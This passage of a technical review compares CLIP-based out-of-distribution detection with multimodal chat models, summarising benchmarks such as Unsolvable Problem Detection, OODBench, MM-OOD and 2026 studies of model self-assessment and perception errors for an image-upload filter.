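ReGuide also needs two answers for every image, and GPT-4o's share of valid answers fell from 87.58% to 79.57% with it. On images that all the models answered validly both with and without ReGuide, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.85% to 92.18%. Its accuracy across all its valid answers rose from 90.64% to 91.59%, but those two figures cover different sets of answers.

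### Questions with no right answer

A chat model can face the same problem in an ordinary question about a picture. If someone asks which animal is in a photograph of a wolf and offers only "cat", "dog" and "rabbit", a good answer is that none of them fits. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, tested this with 2,095 multiple-choice questions of three kinds:

- In 820 questions, they removed the correct option and kept the wrong ones.
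- In 919 questions, they replaced all the options with those of an unrelated question.
- In 356 questions, they paired the question with an unrelated picture.

A model that always refuses would get a perfect score on these questions. Miyai and colleagues therefore count a success only if the model also answers the normal version of the same question correctly. They ask each question several times with the options in different positions, and the model has to be right every time, so a fixed preference for one position doesn't help.

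The table shows results for questions with the correct option removed. "Normal questions" is the accuracy on the normal versions alone, using a prompt designed to raise it, and is an approximate upper limit.

| Model | Normal questions | No hint | "None of the above" as an option | Instruction to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 74.4% | 0.6% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| CogVLM | 71.5% | 0.5% | 39.3% | 3.8% |
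| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3% | 53.2% | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4V | 80.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% |

Without a hint, LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM almost always chose a wrong option. Adding "None of the above" helped both but lowered LLaVA-NeXT-34B's result from 53.2% to 29.9%. The drop may instead come from an instruction to answer directly with a letter, which that version of the prompt also included. In preliminary tests, a prompt with that instruction had made models much worse at recognising unsolvable questions. A website that adds a rejection option should test the whole prompt, since another sentence in it can cancel the benefit.

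Unrelated options were easier to reject than plausible ones. Without a hint, GPT-4V reached 61.2% when all the options came from another question, compared with 49.0% when only the correct one was missing. Training the open models on unsolvable questions improved their results, but questions missing the correct option remained difficult, particularly for small models.

These models date from early 2024 or before, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The method is still useful because it tests rejection and ordinary accuracy together. The pet website could do the same by asking about each test photograph twice, once with the right animal among the options and once without it.

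### What the image encoder passes on

In many multimodal chat models, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which the language model processes along with the prompt. Many open models use an encoder from CLIP or a similar contrastive model. If the encoder gives two different pictures almost the same vectors, the language model has little information to tell them apart, however well it reasons.

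Contrastive training could plausibly cause such losses, because an encoder only has to keep the details that help match a picture to its own caption, and a caption may not mention a dog in the corner of a living room. Chat models can lose less detail than CLIP because many of them use separate vectors for different regions of the picture instead of a single vector for the whole.

*OODBench* provides some indirect evidence. It contains about 40,000 questions about common objects in everyday photographs and street scenes. Each object is in the picture but is incidental to the scene or looks unusual. The researchers chose objects whose correct name got a low score, or a lower score than a different name, from CLIP or BLIP-2, another model that matches images and texts. The hard set contains cases that both models flagged. The chat models were asked both whether the picture contained the object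 and whether it did not, so guessing gives 50%.

This benchmark can label an image out-of-distribution (OOD) even when it contains an object from the class list. For example, a photo with a small dog in the corner would count as OOD, though the pet website should accept it. The results are therefore evidence of how often a chat model overlooks known objects, not of how well it rejects unknown ones.

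| Model | Image encoder listed | Accuracy, ordinary cases | Accuracy, hard cases | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | CLIP | 84.79% | 63.22% | 21.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | CLIP | 90.67% | 66.77% | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | SigLIP and SAM | 89.14% | 61.14% | 28.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | InternViT | 91.66% | 58.49% | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | its own | 90.35% | 68.70% | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | not public | 91.95% | 65.13% | 26.8 |

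All the chat models had trouble with the cases that were hard for CLIP and BLIP-2. The results fit a simple explanation, that small, hidden or oddly shaped objects are hard for most models. They fit less well with the idea that the chat models inherited weaknesses from their encoders. The two models listed with a CLIP encoder lost no more accuracy than the others, and InternVL2.5, which uses a different encoder, lost the most. When the researchers chose hard cases with two other image-text models instead, the accuracy of four chat models changed by no more than 2.2 points.

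The evidence cannot rule out that the chat models inherit limits from their image encoders, because the models also differ in size, training data and language model. A more direct test would change only the encoder and keep the language model and its training fixed.

Asking for a step-by-step analysis did not reliably improve accuracy. It raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini on hard cases from 63.54% to 73.45%, but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary cases from 91.95% to 78.13%. A website could test this approach with the particular model it uses.

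### Labels from a chat model, scores from CLIP

A chat model can also help a CLIP detector without judging the uploads itself. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to extend EOE, which gets its negative labels from a language model. The new method, MM-OOD, gives the chat model pictures as well as names.

For lookalikes, MM-OOD gives the chat model one typical photograph of each known class and prompts it for visually similar things from other categories. The example in the prompt lists "gray wolf", "black stone" and "red panda" for a husky. This did not work well for images far from the known classes, because the photograph kept the suggestions close to the class it showed. For those images, MM-OOD first prompts for an outside category in words, then generates a picture of it with Stable Diffusion and shows the picture to the chat model to get a final name.

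CLIP then compares each upload with the known names and the suggested ones. The score is the highest softmax value among the known names minus a quarter of the highest value among the suggested ones. The chat model runs only during preparation, so scoring an upload takes no more computation than with other CLIP detectors, and every upload gets a score.

With ten ImageNet classes as known and twenty similar ones as OOD, the method's FPR95 was 3.84%, compared with 7.01% for EOE and 5.72% for MCM. Using the true names of the OOD classes lowered it to 0.20%, so the suggested labels still missed some useful ones. Xu and colleagues call the method zero-shot, although the version for similar-looking classes uses photographs of the known classes.

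The benefit nearly disappeared on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The best FPR95 was 57.34%, against 58.27% for EOE under the same conditions. Both are worse than MCM's 42.74% and NegLabel's 25.40% on the same four collections. Even on a narrower task with 200 bird species, random WordNet words gave an FPR95 of 4.30%, close to the 3.90% from the chat model's suggestions. A large dictionary may therefore be better for a long list of classes, and a chat model for a short list with known lookalikes.

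### Evidence from models of 2026

GPT-4o, Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now several generations old. Newer studies of current models give some idea of which problems remain, but they test models on visual questions with right answers and do not measure how well they reject images outside a class list.

#### Stated confidence

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, asked 27 open and 6 proprietary models to predict their own accuracy. Before answering any test questions, each model saw a description of a task, such as counting or reading charts, with two examples, and estimated how many of 100 such questions it would get right. The open models predicted 84% on average and scored 72%. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 underestimated their accuracy by 12 and 18 points, respectively.

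A model can accurately predict its average accuracy but not which tasks it will do worst on. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an average of 86% and scored 87%, but it also predicted that it would do worst at finding small details in large pictures, which was one of its best tasks at 94%. Across pairs of tasks, the open models' predictions identified the harder task 52% of the time, about the same as chance, while the average accuracy of other models identified it 94% of the time.

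Answer probabilities were more informative. Kim and Moon had the models answer five questions of each kind and averaged the probabilities they assigned to their answers. To isolate what was specific to each model, they removed the difficulty that all models share and measured the correlation with the remaining variation in accuracy. The correlation was 0.26 for answer probabilities and 0.12 for the predictions made beforehand; the latter is not clearly different from zero. The confidence that models stated in words just after answering was also not very informative.

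A correlation of 0.26 is modest, and it concerns kinds of tasks, not single pictures. It still gives the pet website a reason to prefer the answer probability over a written "90" when both are available. Only two of the six proprietary models provided these probabilities. With the others, the website would have to use its own labelled photographs to measure how often a written 90 is right.

Of 25 open models, 24 predicted that blur would lower their accuracy, but 23 predicted too large a fall. If the website asked a model whether a blurred upload was clear enough to classify, the model might reject pictures it could have labelled correctly.

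#### Errors of perception

Strong models still make mistakes about what is in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text.

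The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a group. Each group began with a question that at least one model had failed, so the errors are not typical of ordinary pictures. The inconsistency still matters for a detector, because a chat model may accept an image once and reject it the next time, whereas CLIP gives the same score each time it processes the same file. An audit should therefore send each test image more than once.

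Asking a second chat model may not catch the first one's errors, because both may make the same mistake, such as calling a wolf a dog. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures from 24 models on tasks that require an intuitive reading of a scene. A fifth of the failures came from misidentifying an object, a person or a role. When at least five models failed a task, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found a similar overlap in counting, where 61.8% of the questions were failed by every model.

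Counting was also one of CLIP's early weaknesses, so chat models may have inherited limits from their encoders. Kim and Moon's comparison suggests that such limits need not be permanent, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed far more accurate than other models even when pictures contained many objects.

### Which of the CLIP findings carry over

The table groups the main findings about CLIP by what these studies found for chat models. Most of the direct evidence comes from 2024 models.

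| Finding with CLIP | Result with chat models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalikes are harder to detect than remote images | carries over | Kim and colleagues; missing options in Miyai and colleagues |
| Labels for outside content improve detection | carries over | ReGuide |
| An added label can match a known image and cause a false alarm | carries over | GPT-4o's FPR95 with ReGuide |
| The wording of the prompt changes the result | carries over | Miyai and colleagues |
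| Known objects are easy to miss in crowded pictures | carries over | *OODBench* |
| The order of the class names has no effect | does not carry over | InternVL2-26B |
| Every image gets a score | does not carry over | invalid answers |
| A threshold can accept almost any chosen share of known images | does not carry over for several models | scores of 0 and 100 |
| Adding a name changes the right threshold | not measured | |
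| Adjusting a temperature repairs the stated probability | not measured | |
| Results on web photographs may not hold for medical or satellite images | not measured | |

Shorter lists of known classes probably make detection easier for chat models too. GPT-4o's AUROC over all OOD images was 98.26% with the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the known classes and 88.50% with the 200 ImageNet classes. But the two tests also used different images, and GPT-4o gave a valid answer for only 66.42% of the small CIFAR-10 pictures. Testing the same images with lists of different lengths would separate these effects.

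Temperature adjustment is unlikely to help with the confidence scores that a model writes. If a hundred uploads all get a score of 100, dividing by a temperature leaves them tied. Answer probabilities vary more finely, so they are better candidates for setting a threshold and for calibration. The 200-class test could check this on current models by recording both the probability of "none of these classes" and the written score for each picture.
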